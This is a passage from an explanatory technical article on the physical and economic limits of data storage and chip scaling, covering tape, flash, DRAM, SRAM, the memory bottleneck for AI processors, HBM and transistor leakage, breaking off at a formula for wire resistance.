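A tape cartridge holds about a kilometre of half-inch plastic ribbon with a magnetic coating. That gives it about 12 square metres of recording surface, roughly a hundred times as much as a ten-platter hard disk. Tape can therefore match a disk's capacity with bits a hundred times larger.

Disks and tapes had similar densities early on. IEEE Spectrum's *Why the Future of Data Storage is (Still) Magnetic Tape*, written by a tape researcher at IBM, attributes disks' later lead to their much larger market, which paid for far more research. Fontana and colleagues put 2016 sales of the main type of tape cartridge at $0.65 billion, compared with $26.8 billion for disk drives.

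The main type of tape is LTO (Linear Tape-Open), a standard run by IBM, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Quantum. According to Lantz, a bit on an LTO-9 tape, the generation introduced in 2021, measures 1,150 nanometres across the track and 47 along it. A bit on a 2023 hard disk measured about 49 by 10 nanometres. Most of the remaining room to shrink tape bits is therefore in the width of the tracks.

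The tracks are wide because flexible tape wanders sideways as it runs past the head. Engineers set the width so that the sensor stays on its own track despite errors in position:

track width = sensor width + 6√2 × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the position error. In a 2020 demonstration, IBM and Fujifilm used a sensor 29 nanometres wide and kept σ to 3.2 nanometres. The formula then gives a track 56 nanometres wide, a twentieth of the LTO-9 width. The density was 317 gigabits per square inch, enough for a cartridge of 580 TB. Another group has since reported 400 gigabits.

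Tape is also further than disks from the point where heat erases data. Lantz's figures for particle size and anisotropy imply a ratio of energy barrier to thermal energy of about 135 in IBM's earlier 20 TB tape and 80 in the record-setting one. Disk designers want at least 60, and by that standard the particles in the record tape could lose only another quarter of their volume. Tape can probably get well over ten times denser than today's without heat-assisted writing, but going far beyond the laboratory records would take more stable particles or fewer of them per bit.

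### Roadmaps and products

The current generation, LTO-10, came out in 2025 with a capacity of 30 TB. Lauhoff and Shahidi put its density at about 20 gigabits per square inch, so the 2020 laboratory record is about sixteen times higher. A 40 TB cartridge followed, with shipments due in early 2026. heise's *Tape Backup* attributes the extra capacity to a thinner base material, which lets a longer tape fit on the reel.

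Tape makers have repeatedly lowered their capacity targets. The table gives uncompressed capacity in terabytes. The original LTO-9 target comes from Blocks and Files, and the other figures in the first two columns come from *LTO-9 Specs Reveal Compromise* (Woodie, 2020). The 2025 roadmap comes from heise.

| Generation | Roadmap before 2020 | Roadmap of 2020 | Roadmap of 2025 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
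| LTO-9 | 24 | 18 | – | 18 |
| LTO-10 | 48 | 36 | 40 | 30, then 40 |
| LTO-11 | 96 | 72 | 70 | – |
| LTO-12 | 192 | 144 | 120 | – |
| LTO-13 | – | – | 210 | – |
| LTO-14 | – | – | 365 | – |

Announcements often quote much larger capacities because they assume that the tape drive will compress the data 2.5-fold. StorageNewsletter's *LTO Program Announces New 40TB LTO-10 Tape Cartridge Specifications* (2025) lists LTO-14 at 913 TB, which is the same 365 TB multiplied by 2.5. That target still stood in October 2026, according to Shilov's *LTO roadmap extends to 365 TB per cartridge* (2026).

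Forecasts of tape density have been too high. In 2015 an industry consortium predicted 91 gigabits per square inch by 2025, but LTO-10 has 20, and IBM's more expensive enterprise cartridge of 2023 has 26. Cideciyan's *End to Tape Storage Not on Horizon* describes the consortium's next roadmap, which projected growth of 34 per cent a year to 278 gigabits per square inch in 2029. Tape density would now have to more than double every year to reach that target. According to Fujifilm's *Future Tape Technology*, hard disks sold in 2008 already had about that density.

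The newer LTO roadmap is much less ambitious. Each generation holds about 1.75 times as much as the one before, and recent generations have arrived nearly four years apart. If that continues, capacity will grow by about 15 per cent a year and LTO-14 will arrive around 2040. A 365 TB cartridge with the same length of tape as today's 40 TB version would need about 180 gigabits per square inch, a density that IBM and Sony exceeded in the laboratory in 2017.

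Products therefore fell behind for reasons other than physics, including engineering. The 2020 demonstration read the tape with a single sensor from a disk drive, whereas a commercial drive reads and writes up to 32 tracks at once on removable tape that must also work in other drives. Blocks and Files' *Latest generation LTO-10 tape arrives at Spectra Logic* reports that IBM's LTO-10 drive supported only 30 TB when the specification allowed 36 TB.

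Commercial choices also held tape back. The LTO group said it cut the capacity of LTO-9 to balance cost against benefit for the current market. Competition is also weak. In 2017, Fontana and colleagues counted one maker of drives and two of tape. A patent dispute between the two tape makers, Sony and Fujifilm, kept most customers from getting LTO-8 tapes until the end of 2019, about two years after the drives went on sale.

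Higher demand for tape could pay for faster development. The LTO Program says it shipped 57 per cent more capacity in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. *Fujifilm Bets $63M On 100TB Magnetic Tape Storage As AI Data Swells* (Leong, 2026) reports that Fujifilm is investing ¥10 billion, or about $63 million, to increase tape production fivefold by fiscal 2028. But that money is for making more tape, which adds storage even if the tape gets no denser.

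### Areal and volumetric density

Volumetric density measures bits per unit of volume rather than surface area, so it also rises when a maker fits more surface into the same box. A 40 TB tape cartridge stores about 170 GB per cubic centimetre and a 44 TB hard disk about 110, even though a square inch of the disk holds around a hundred times as much data as a square inch of tape. The comparison slightly favours tape because it excludes the volume of the separate drive that the cartridge needs.

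Fontana and colleagues used this distinction to compare how four storage media were gaining capacity in 2017. Tape makers still had room to shrink their bits. Hard disk makers had almost none, so they added platters. Optical disc makers had a little room and added layers. Flash memory, which stores charge in cells on a chip, had run out of room to shrink, so its makers stacked cells in 40 or more layers.

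Stacking lowers the cost per bit only if the extra layers are cheap to make. A flash factory can process many layers in one step, so its costs rise much more slowly than capacity. Adding platters or optical layers reduces the cost per bit much less, which helps explain why flash kept growing rapidly through stacking while optical discs did not.

The table combines their figures with Lauhoff and Shahidi's more recent ones. Densities are in gigabits per square inch, and the flash figures include all the layers in a chip.

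| Medium | 2008 | 2016 | 2025 | Growth per year, 2008–16 | Growth per year, 2012–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTO tape | 0.9 | 4.1 | 20 | 21% | 19% |
| Hard disk | 380 | 1,100 | 2,130 | 14% | 8.5% |
| Flash | 200 | 2,000 | 18,600 | 33% | 31% |

Blu-ray is omitted because its density hardly changed; Fontana and colleagues put a three-layer disc at 75. The growth rate for tape depends on which product is used. Lauhoff (2025) ended the series with IBM's enterprise cartridge and found growth of 26 per cent a year up to 2023.

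Higher density should make storage cheaper. If the cost per unit of surface stays constant and density grows by a fraction α each year, the cost per bit falls by a fraction α/(1 + α) each year. Doubling density every two years, as in Moore's law, means that density grows 41 per cent a year and the cost per bit falls 29 per cent a year. None of the three media reached either rate over these periods.

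The formula predicts that flash would become 24 per cent cheaper per bit each year from 2012 to 2025, but Lauhoff and Shahidi report only 17 per cent. A unit of chip area must therefore have become about 9 per cent more expensive each year, which fits the growing number of layers to process. The cost per bit of disks fell 13 per cent a year, faster than the 8 per cent expected from density alone, probably because adding platters spread the cost of the motor, case and electronics over more surface.

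Tape's price per terabyte fell by 14 per cent a year, close to the predicted 16. Its density grew more than twice as fast as disk density, but its price advantage did not widen. In 2012 disk storage cost about 3.3 times as much per terabyte as tape cartridges, according to figures from Fontana and colleagues. In 2025 disks cost about $15 per terabyte and tape about $5, or $2 after compression, so the ratio without compression was about three. Lantz had predicted in 2024 that tape's cost advantage would grow exponentially.

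Tape is also a poor substitute for disks when users need data quickly. Finding a file on a tape takes about a minute, according to IEEE Spectrum, compared with 5 to 10 milliseconds on a disk. Data centres can free up disks by moving rarely used files to tape, but they can't move data that their processors need at short notice.

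## Memory chips: flash, DRAM and SRAM

Processors get data quickly from memory chips, which come in three main kinds. Flash keeps its data without power and serves as fast storage. DRAM, a computer's main working memory, loses its data within a fraction of a second unless the chip keeps rewriting it. SRAM is faster than both and sits on the processor itself. Manufacturers make all three on silicon wafers with similar tools, and shrinking the memory cells became difficult for all three in the 2010s. Flash makers began stacking cells, and density kept growing by about 30 per cent a year. Growth in DRAM density slowed to roughly a doubling per decade. SRAM cells are about the same size today as in 2020.

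The flash density below comes from Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026), the DRAM density from Patel, Koch and Tanj's *The Memory Wall* (2024), and the SRAM density from *Memory* by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. The DRAM figure is for a Micron chip one generation behind the current one.

| Memory | Billion bits per mm² | What stores the data |
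|---|---|---|
| Flash | 37.6 | Charge trapped in a transistor, in 332 layers |
| DRAM | 0.435 | Charge in a capacitor, with one transistor as a switch |
| SRAM | 0.038 | A loop of transistors, usually six per bit |

### Flash: why flat cells stopped shrinking

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer, surrounded by insulator, that can trap electrons. To write, the chip applies a high voltage that pushes electrons through the insulator into this layer, where they stay for years. The trapped charge raises the voltage at which the transistor switches on, and the chip reads the cell by finding that voltage. A cell with two distinguishable voltage ranges stores one bit. Each further bit doubles the number of ranges, so four bits need sixteen.

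The number of trapped electrons that shifts the switching voltage by ΔV is

N = C × ΔV / q

where q is the charge of one electron and C is the capacitance between the trapping layer and the electrode that controls the cell. Smaller cells have less capacitance. For a flat cell 15 nanometres wide, C is only a few attofarads (10⁻¹⁸ farads). At 3 attofarads, 19 electrons shift the voltage by one volt. If a three-bit cell has to fit eight ranges into 6 volts, about 14 electrons separate each range from the next, and a cell that leaks a handful of them over several years may give the wrong answer.

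Neighbouring cells also interfered with each other, because charging the trapping layer of one cell slightly shifts the voltage of the next through the thin insulator between them. The effect grows as the gap narrows. Makers could correct some of the resulting errors with extra bits and slower, more careful writing, but below about 15 nanometres this cost more than the smaller cells saved.

### Flash: stacking

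Stacking let manufacturers make cells larger again. They deposit hundreds of thin films on a wafer, etch narrow holes through all of them, and line each hole with a charge-trapping film and a silicon channel. They then replace every second film with metal. A cell forms wherever a metal layer surrounds a hole, so one hole through 300 metal layers creates 300 cells. Each cell wraps around its channel, so it can hold many more electrons than a flat cell.

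Stacked cells take up much more area than flat ones did. Kioxia's 332-layer chip stores four bits per cell and 37.6 billion bits per square millimetre, which works out to one hole for every 35,000 square nanometres of chip. A flat cell with 15-nanometre lines covered about 900 square nanometres. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the larger figure includes space the chip uses for other purposes. Even so, a stacked chip needs roughly 40 layers to hold as many cells as a flat chip of the same area, and Kioxia's holds about eight times as many as the flat chip.

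The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in August 2026 how many layers each maker had in volume production, as reported by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis：闪存制造正“由钨转钼”*. The table's entries for the next generations come from Kioxia, TechSpot's *SK Hynix moves 375-layer NAND into mass production, replacing tungsten with molybdenum* (2026), and two Tom's Hardware reports, *Samsung unveils 10th Gen V-NAND* and *Micron's next-generation 3D NAND to double bit density with over 400 layers*.

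| Maker | Layers in volume production | Next generation | Billion bits per mm², next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 321 | 375 | – |
| Samsung | 286 | over 400 | 28 |
| Micron | 276 | over 400 | 42 |
| Kioxia and SanDisk | 218 | 332 | 37.6 |

A flash chip with more layers is not necessarily denser. Samsung's new chip stores only three bits per cell, so it has the same density as another Samsung chip that stores four. Even after adjusting for bits per cell, Samsung fits about a fifth fewer bits into each layer than Kioxia. Most of Kioxia's density gain came from adding layers. According to TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, Kioxia's 332-layer generation is 59 per cent denser than its 218-layer one, and the extra layers alone would have raised density by 52 per cent.

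Flash makers have little room left to increase capacity by storing more bits per cell. Going from three bits to four adds a third to capacity but doubles the number of voltage ranges from 8 to 16. A fifth bit would add a quarter to capacity and require 32 ranges. Kioxia describes slow writing as a critical problem even at four bits, because the chip has to set each cell's voltage more precisely.

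### How high a stack can go

The holes are the hardest part to make. A stack of 300 layers is more than ten micrometres tall and each hole is roughly a tenth of a micrometre wide, so its depth is over a hundred times its width. The etching gas does not easily reach the bottom, and the hole tends to narrow, bend or twist with depth. Manufacturers therefore build tall stacks in two or three sections and etch each one separately, but this repeats some of the most expensive steps and requires aligning millions of holes per square millimetre. A longer channel also carries less current, which makes its cells harder to read. Thinner layers would shorten the channel, but they would also bring the cells closer together vertically, so the cells would interfere with each other again.

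Some manufacturers have already had to replace the tungsten in the metal layers with molybdenum. According to SemiAnalysis, tungsten fails above about 300 layers because its resistance is too high, the fluorine used to deposit it causes leakage, and it does not fill the deep structures properly. Molybdenum does better in all three respects. Samsung has used it in production since 2024 and Micron since 2025. It needs new equipment, partly because the compounds that supply the metal are solid at room temperature and factories have to heat them precisely to turn them into gas.

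A simple formula shows why the cost saving from each extra layer shrinks. If a wafer costs A for the steps that all layers share and b for each of its N layers, then

cost per bit ∝ A/N + b

If the shared steps cost as much as the layers do at 100 layers, going from 100 layers to 300 cuts the cost per bit by a third, but going from 300 to 1,000 cuts it by only another 18 per cent. The cost per bit never falls below b, the cost of the layers themselves. In practice b is not constant either, because taller stacks need extra sections. Both effects help explain why flash has become cheaper more slowly than expected from its rising density alone.

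If density keeps growing by about 30 per cent a year and all of the growth comes from height, the number of layers will have to rise from 332 to 1,000 by about 2030. Kioxia and SanDisk hope to achieve this by bonding finished stacks on top of each other. TrendForce's *Kioxia, SanDisk to Demonstrate QLC NAND Using Multi-Stacked Cell Architecture* (2026) reports that the companies have made four-bit cells work in such a structure. Bonding avoids etching one very deep hole, but each stack still needs its own processed wafer. Cost may therefore rise almost as fast as capacity, as it did when platters were added to hard disks or layers to optical discs.

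### DRAM: why a capacitor needs tens of thousands of electrons

A DRAM cell consists of a transistor and a capacitor, which stores a bit as the presence or absence of charge. The cells form a grid. A wire called the wordline switches on all the transistors in a row, and each capacitor then shares its charge with its column's wire, the bitline. A sense amplifier at the end of the bitline detects the small change in voltage and amplifies it into a clear 0 or 1, which also writes the full value back into the cell. Charge leaks constantly, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell as often as about every 32 milliseconds.

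The bitline connects to many cells and has a much larger capacitance than any of them, so it dilutes the charge. If the bitline starts at half the supply voltage V, a cell changes it by

signal = (V/2) × C_cell / (C_cell + C_bitline)

Patel and colleagues put the capacitance of a DRAM cell at 6 to 7 femtofarads (10⁻¹⁵ farads) and that of a bitline at more than 30. With a 1-volt supply, a 6.5-femtofarad cell holds about 40,000 electrons and produces a signal of at most 89 millivolts. Halving the cell's capacitance lowers that maximum to 49 millivolts, and leakage since the last refresh reduces the signal further. The sense amplifier has to detect the signal despite random differences between its transistors, which grow as the transistors shrink.

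A flash cell can work with far fewer electrons than a DRAM cell because its charge never leaves the cell. The charge controls a current supplied from elsewhere on the chip, so the storage transistor is also an amplifier. In DRAM, the stored charge is the signal, so the minimum charge is a limit of DRAM's circuit design. Halving the length of the bitlines, for example, would allow half the capacitance with the same signal, but would also require twice as many sense amplifiers, which take up much of the area that smaller cells would save.

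Keeping the charge constant while shrinking the cell has forced capacitors to become very tall. For a thin pillar the capacitance follows

C ∝ k × diameter × height / thickness

where k describes how well the insulating film stores charge and the thickness is that of the film. Suppose engineers halve the area of a cell with the same film. The diameter falls by a factor of 1.4, the height has to rise by a factor of 1.4, and the ratio of height to width doubles. Capacitors are now about 1,000 nanometres tall and a few tens wide, and Patel and colleagues describe the ratio as approaching 100 to 1. Each one needs several defect-free films, a few nanometres thick, all the way down the hole.

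Improving the capacitor's dielectric film can help only a little more. Choe reports in *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* that manufacturers have thinned it to 6 or 7 nanometres. Thinning it further lets more charge leak through. Replacing it with strontium titanate, which has a higher dielectric constant, would also require electrodes made of ruthenium, an expensive metal. Cell capacitance has meanwhile dropped below 10 femtofarads, and manufacturers want to keep it above 6 or 7.

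### How far DRAM has slowed

DRAM density once doubled every 18 months, which is growth of 59 per cent a year. Patel and colleagues find that it took the whole decade to 2024 to double again, which is 7 per cent a year. Choe's measurements of individual generations show the same slowdown. Micron used to shrink each dimension of its cells to between 0.75 and 0.85 of its previous size with each generation. A factor of 0.8 fits 56 per cent more cells into the same area. Around 2019 the factor rose to 0.92, which fits only 18 per cent more.

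According to Micron's October 2026 roadmap, as summarised in HardverFokusz.hu's *DDR6 és 400 rétegű NAND* (2026), a DRAM wafer holds 400 times as many bits in 2026 as in 1995. That is an average increase of 21 per cent a year, but growth slowed over the period, and part of the increase came from a switch to larger wafers.

The change is less clear in prices, which swing with supply and demand. Patel and colleagues find that the price per bit took about ten years to fall tenfold, compared with five years in earlier periods. Their figures for the most common chip show even less progress. It cost about $3 per gigabyte when it reached high volume around 2016, rose to nearly $5, and was back at about $3 in 2024. Slower density growth makes such swings larger because manufacturers can no longer get many more bits from the same wafers and have to build factories to increase supply.

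### Vertical transistors and three-dimensional DRAM

Engineers measure the area of a memory cell in units of F², where F is the width of the narrowest line the factory can print. DRAM cells have covered 6F² since 2007. The smallest possible cell in a flat grid is 2F by 2F, or 4F², because each line needs a gap of equal width beside it. Moving to 4F² would fit 50 per cent more cells into the same space without printing finer lines, but this requires standing the transistor upright with the capacitor directly on top.

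DRAM makers disagree about whether this is worth doing. The dates below come from EconoTimes' *Samsung and CXMT Advance 4F² DRAM as Micron Develops 3D Options* (2026) and TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Produces Sub-10nm 10a DRAM Working Die Using 4F Square, VCT* (2026).

| Maker | Plan for 4F² cells | Plan for 3D DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT (China) | Server memory samples by the end of 2026 | – |
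| Samsung | Working chip in March 2026, mass production reportedly in 2028 | Three generations after its first 4F² chip |
| SK hynix | Reportedly one generation later than Samsung | On its roadmap, no date |
| Micron | None | Two generations in development, no date |

Micron rejected the 4F² design in October 2026 after about two decades of research. It had concluded that 4F² cells offer no meaningful gain in density, cost more to make and leave little room for further shrinking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM*. DIGITIMES's *Micron dismisses 4F-squared DRAM as CXMT presses ahead* (2026) traces the cost objection to the capacitor. The formula for a pillar supports that objection. To hold the same charge in two-thirds of the area, the capacitor needs a height-to-width ratio 50% higher. An upright transistor does not lower that ratio, which is already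 what makes DRAM hard to shrink.

CXMT has more to gain from adopting 4F² than its rivals do, because export controls keep it from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest lines. Nam (2026), in *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance*, reports that it was until recently using a process of about 16 nanometres. A 4F² cell at 16 nanometres covers about the same area as a 6F² cell at 13, and the leading makers already print lines just over 10 nanometres wide. CXMT could therefore be first to sell the new cell and still have less dense memory than its rivals. It has not disclosed what share of its chips work.

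Micron instead plans to keep shrinking the existing cell. Its next generation is due in the second half of 2027 with about 25 per cent more bits per unit area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap*. If later generations matched that gain and arrived every two years, density would double in about six years, faster than in the recent past. But Scott DeBoer, Micron's president, said that "DRAM is nearing atomic limits at this point", and expects only "several more" generations of flat cells.

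Three-dimensional DRAM would stack layers of cells as flash does, and it is the only one of these proposals that could bring back sustained growth. Stacking DRAM is much harder than stacking flash because every cell still needs a capacitor, which has to lie on its side to fit into a layer. A capacitor 1,000 nanometres long and 30 wide covers about 35 times the area of a present-day cell, so a chip using such capacitors would need dozens of layers just to match the density of flat DRAM. Stacked flash took two or three generations to become cheaper than flat flash. If Samsung's schedule holds and each generation takes two years, its first 3D DRAM will arrive around 2034.

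Choe describes another possible DRAM cell, with two transistors and no capacitor, which might be ready around 2028 or later. One transistor holds the charge on its gate and amplifies it, as in flash. Intel's DRAM of 1973 worked in much the same way, before better sense amplifiers made the single-transistor cell practical.

### SRAM: the cell that stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell stores a bit in two pairs of transistors, with each pair holding the other in its current state. Two more transistors connect these to the wires that read and write the bit. The circuit immediately replaces any charge that leaks away, so SRAM needs no refreshing and responds very quickly. However, it takes up about 120F² per bit, 20 times as much area as DRAM with lines of the same width.

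The next table gives the area of the densest SRAM cell in recent manufacturing processes. The process names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. TSMC published the 2-nanometre figure, and the others come from two Tom's Hardware articles, *TSMC's 3nm Node* and *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*.

| Process | Cell area (µm²) |
|---|---|
| TSMC 5 nm | 0.021 |
| TSMC 3 nm, first version | 0.0199 |
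| TSMC 3 nm, second version | 0.021 |
| TSMC 2 nm | 0.021 |
| Intel 4 | 0.024 |
| Intel 18A | 0.021 |

Between TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre processes, SRAM density rose by at most 5 per cent, while logic, the circuits that calculate, became 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* called the result catastrophic for SRAM. Logic designers can save space by using fewer or narrower transistors in each gate and by rearranging the wiring. The densest SRAM cells already used the smallest transistors available, so designers could not save space in comparable ways. The transistors in a cell must also match each other closely, or the cell may lose its bit when the chip reads it. Random variation affects smaller transistors more, and a chip with hundreds of millions of cells must work despite the worst of them.

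TSMC's 2-nanometre process raised SRAM density by 10 per cent, to 38.1 million bits per square millimetre, with a cell no smaller than the one from 2020. Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that designers gave more of the area to cells and less to the circuits around them. This approach can add at most another 25 per cent, because cells of 0.021 square micrometres with nothing around them would reach 47.6 million bits per square millimetre. A newer 2-nanometre design that TSMC presented at the VLSI Symposium (2026) has a slightly lower density of 37.4 million bits per square millimetre.

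In TSMC's 2-nanometre process, SRAM density improved nearly as much as that of the rest of the chip, but mainly because improvement in the rest had slowed. TSMC puts the overall gain in chip density at just over 15 per cent.

When one part of a chip stops shrinking while the rest continues, it takes up a growing share of the area. If logic becomes 1.65 times as dense and SRAM does not change, a chip that was half SRAM and half logic by area shrinks by only a fifth, and SRAM then fills 62 per cent of it. Designers must either pay for that area or accept less memory close to the arithmetic units.

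### Why an AI processor waits for memory

A language model's parameters, also called its weights, are too large to keep on the processor. Storing 70 gigabytes of them in TSMC's densest SRAM would take about 14,700 square millimetres, or about 17 dies of the largest size a standard lithography machine can print. Nearly all AI processors therefore keep the weights in DRAM next to the chip and fetch them as needed. If the data arrives too slowly, the arithmetic circuits sit idle.

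Arithmetic intensity measures how much work a processor gets out of each fetch:

arithmetic intensity = operations performed / bytes fetched from memory

A processor's break-even value is its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth, measured in operations per byte. If a workload performs fewer operations than this for each byte it moves to or from memory, memory bandwidth limits its speed, and raising the processor's peak speed would not help.

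An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it breaks even at about 600 operations per byte. Now let it generate text for a single user with a model that has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. To produce a token, it has to fetch every weight once and use it for one multiplication and one addition:

- Arithmetic: 2 × 70 billion operations take 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed.
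- Fetching: 70 billion bytes take 21 milliseconds.

The arithmetic intensity is 2 operations per byte, three hundred times too low to keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. The chip produces at most 48 tokens per second, and these circuits are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Doubling their speed would save 0.035 milliseconds per token, while doubling the memory bandwidth would save more than 10 milliseconds.

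Companies that run these models get around this by serving many users together. The chip fetches a weight once and applies it to one token for each user, so 300 users would bring the intensity up to the break-even value. But the chip also has to fetch a record of each user's conversation, called the key-value cache, which other users can't share. In a model laid out like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache for a 10,000-token conversation takes about 1.6 gigabytes if each number is one byte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for about six such users beside the weights. Spreading the model over many chips makes room for more, but fetching their caches keeps the intensity at about 100 operations per byte or less however many users there are, so memory remains the bottleneck for long conversations.

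Training suffers less from this problem. The model processes thousands of known tokens at once, so each weight is used thousands of times per fetch. The same holds when a model reads a user's prompt. Reinforcement learning is an exception, because the model must generate long answers during training to learn from them. The growing use of lengthy reasoning therefore makes AI more dependent on memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that bandwidth on Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. In *AI+HW 2035*, a roadmap by researchers from universities and chip companies, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) call data movement the dominant bottleneck for large models.

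### How high-bandwidth memory works

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) increases bandwidth without changing the DRAM cell. Manufacturers stack several DRAM dies on a base die and connect them with thousands of vertical wires that pass through the silicon. The stack sits a few millimetres from the processor, on a shared slab with very fine wiring. Short, dense wiring makes it possible to use far more connections than a circuit board allows:

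bandwidth = number of data wires × bits per second on each wire

An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data wires, while an ordinary low-power DRAM chip has 16. At 8 billion bits per second each, the stack's wires carry about 1 terabyte per second in total. The next generation, HBM4, doubles the wires per stack to 2,048.

When a DRAM bank opens a row, its sense amplifiers read about 8,000 bits, but only 256 of them leave the bank at a time, so the cells could deliver much more bandwidth than they do. Wiring and packaging have therefore limited bandwidth, and improving them can raise it even when cell density stays the same, but doing so is expensive. According to Patel and colleagues, the vertical wires and their supporting circuits make an HBM die twice as large as a standard die of the same capacity, and HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte in 2024. They attributed more than half of the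 H100's manufacturing cost to HBM.

Taller stacks hold more data. Stacks of 8 or 12 dies were typical in 2024, and stacks of 16 were planned. But a single bad die or connection can ruin the whole stack. If each die is added successfully 98 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of 8-die stacks work but only 72 per cent of 16-die stacks. The stack also has to be level with the processor beside it so that one cooler can cover both, and the HBM4 standard limits its height to 775 micrometres. Split between 16 dies and a base, that leaves about 45 micrometres for each, including the solder bumps between them. Bonding copper directly to copper would remove the bumps and make room for 20 dies or more, but the surfaces have to be almost perfectly flat, and in 2024 no manufacturer was close to using the method in volume production.

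The length of the processor's edge limits how many memory stacks can fit beside it. Each stack is about 11 millimetres wide, and the longest side of a full-size die is 33 millimetres, so three fit along each long side. Joining several dies makes room for more, but edge length grows more slowly than area. Doubling the width of a square processor quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge for memory. More wires per stack help, but the connections then take up more silicon.

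Placing memory on top of the processor would remove the edge problem, since connections could cover the whole surface. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Micron is developing a version called vHBM for this purpose. Heat makes this difficult because DRAM capacitors leak faster when they are hot. Above about 85°C, a chip usually has to refresh them twice as often, which uses more power and leaves less time for useful reads. In an ordinary HBM stack, heat from the base has to escape through all the dies above it, and each added die lengthens the path. Memory on top of a processor would also be in the path of the processor's own heat, around 1,000 watts.

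## How much smaller and denser transistors can get

Unlike SRAM cells, the transistors that do a processor's arithmetic are still getting denser, but their density now doubles roughly every four to seven years instead of every two. A transistor on a leading chip still takes up a square more than 100 silicon lattice cells across, so physical limits still allow some increase in density. Manufacturers know several ways to achieve this, but each is difficult and expensive, and most can be used only once.

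### What a transistor does and how large it is

A transistor is an electronic switch. Current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, is separated from the channel by a very thin insulator, and its voltage controls whether the channel conducts. CMOS, the technology behind nearly all digital chips, pairs two types of transistor. The n-type conducts when its gate voltage is high, and the p-type conducts when its gate voltage is low. One of each makes an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1.

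Process names such as "2 nm" once matched the size of real features but now only label generations, so they easily mislead. IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip*, for example, describes the company's latest transistor nodes as 0.7 nanometres wide, then explains near the end that the number no longer matches the width of the wires.

Two other lengths largely determine density. The gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, and the cell height is the height of the rows in which designers lay out logic circuits. A NAND gate, a common circuit with four transistors, is typically three gate pitches wide and one cell high, so

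density ≈ 4 / (3 × gate pitch × cell height)

IBM's experimental 2 nm process of 2021 had a gate pitch of 45 to 48 nanometres and a cell height of 120 to 140 nanometres, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026). The midpoints of these ranges give a density of about 220 million transistors per square millimetre.

A square millimetre contains 10¹² square nanometres, so at a density of about 250 million transistors per square millimetre, each transistor has 4,000 square nanometres of chip area, equal to a square 63 nanometres wide. Silicon's crystal lattice repeats every 0.54 nanometres, so about 116 lattice cells fit along each side of the square, and a layer of silicon one cell thick beneath it contains more than 100,000 atoms. A hundredfold increase in density would shrink the square's width to 6 nanometres, or about a dozen lattice cells.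 A gate, its insulation and its wires would not fit in that area, so a gain that large would require many layers of transistors.

### Leakage and random variation

When a channel is short, the drain's electric field reaches far into it and weakens the gate's control, so current leaks through even when the transistor is off. Engineers measure this control by how many millivolts of gate voltage change the current tenfold. In an ordinary transistor at room temperature, that figure cannot fall below 60 millivolts because heat spreads out the electrons' energies.

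Small differences in the voltage needed to change a transistor's current tenfold greatly affect how much current still flows when it is off. Suppose a transistor switches on at 350 millivolts. If 70 millivolts change the current tenfold, turning the gate off cuts the current by a factor of 100,000. If it takes 100 millivolts, the factor is only about 3,000. More Than Moore gives a figure of 80 to 100 millivolts for older, flat transistors.

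Electrons can also tunnel through the barrier that an "off" channel puts in their way, because they behave as waves. The probability falls exponentially with the barrier's length L:

probability of tunnelling ≈ exp(−2κL)

Here κ depends on the height of the barrier and on how heavy the electrons behave inside the material. For a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and electrons with a fifth of their normal mass, roughly as in silicon, κ is about 1.25 per nanometre:

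| Barrier length | Chance of tunnelling through |
|---|---|
| 10 nm | 1 in 79 billion |
| 5 nm | 1 in 280,000 |
| 3 nm | 1 in 1,900 |

Heat lifts an electron over the same barrier about once in 110,000 attempts, so tunnelling becomes the larger leak a little below 5 nanometres. This rough calculation agrees with a 2015 estimate, cited in Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*, that silicon gates cannot work below 4 or 5 nanometres. The limit depends on the material. For a material in which electrons behave as if they were two and a half times heavier, the same calculation gives about 3 nanometres.

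Gates on leading chips are still around 15 nanometres long, and shortening them would do little for density. A gate pitch of 45 nanometres has to hold the gate, about 6 nanometres of insulation on each side, and a metal contact of about 18 nanometres. Cutting the gate to 5 nanometres would reduce the pitch to 35 and raise density by only 29 per cent. Shrinking the contacts would help too, but smaller contacts have higher resistance.

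Random variation becomes a problem well before tunnelling does. No two transistors have the same arrangement of atoms, so they switch on at slightly different voltages, and the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the gate's area. If the standard deviation is 20 millivolts, the most extreme of 100 billion transistors will differ from the average by nearly seven standard deviations, or about 130 millivolts. If it switches on at a voltage that much below average, it leaks about 70 times as much as a typical one. Halving the gate area raises the worst deviation to about 190 millivolts, more than half of the 350-millivolt switching voltage. Designers can add spare circuits and safety margins, but both use up some of the area that smaller transistors save.

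### Narrower wires and the light that prints them

Smaller transistors need narrower wires to connect them. A wire's resistance is

resistance = resistivity × length / (width × height)

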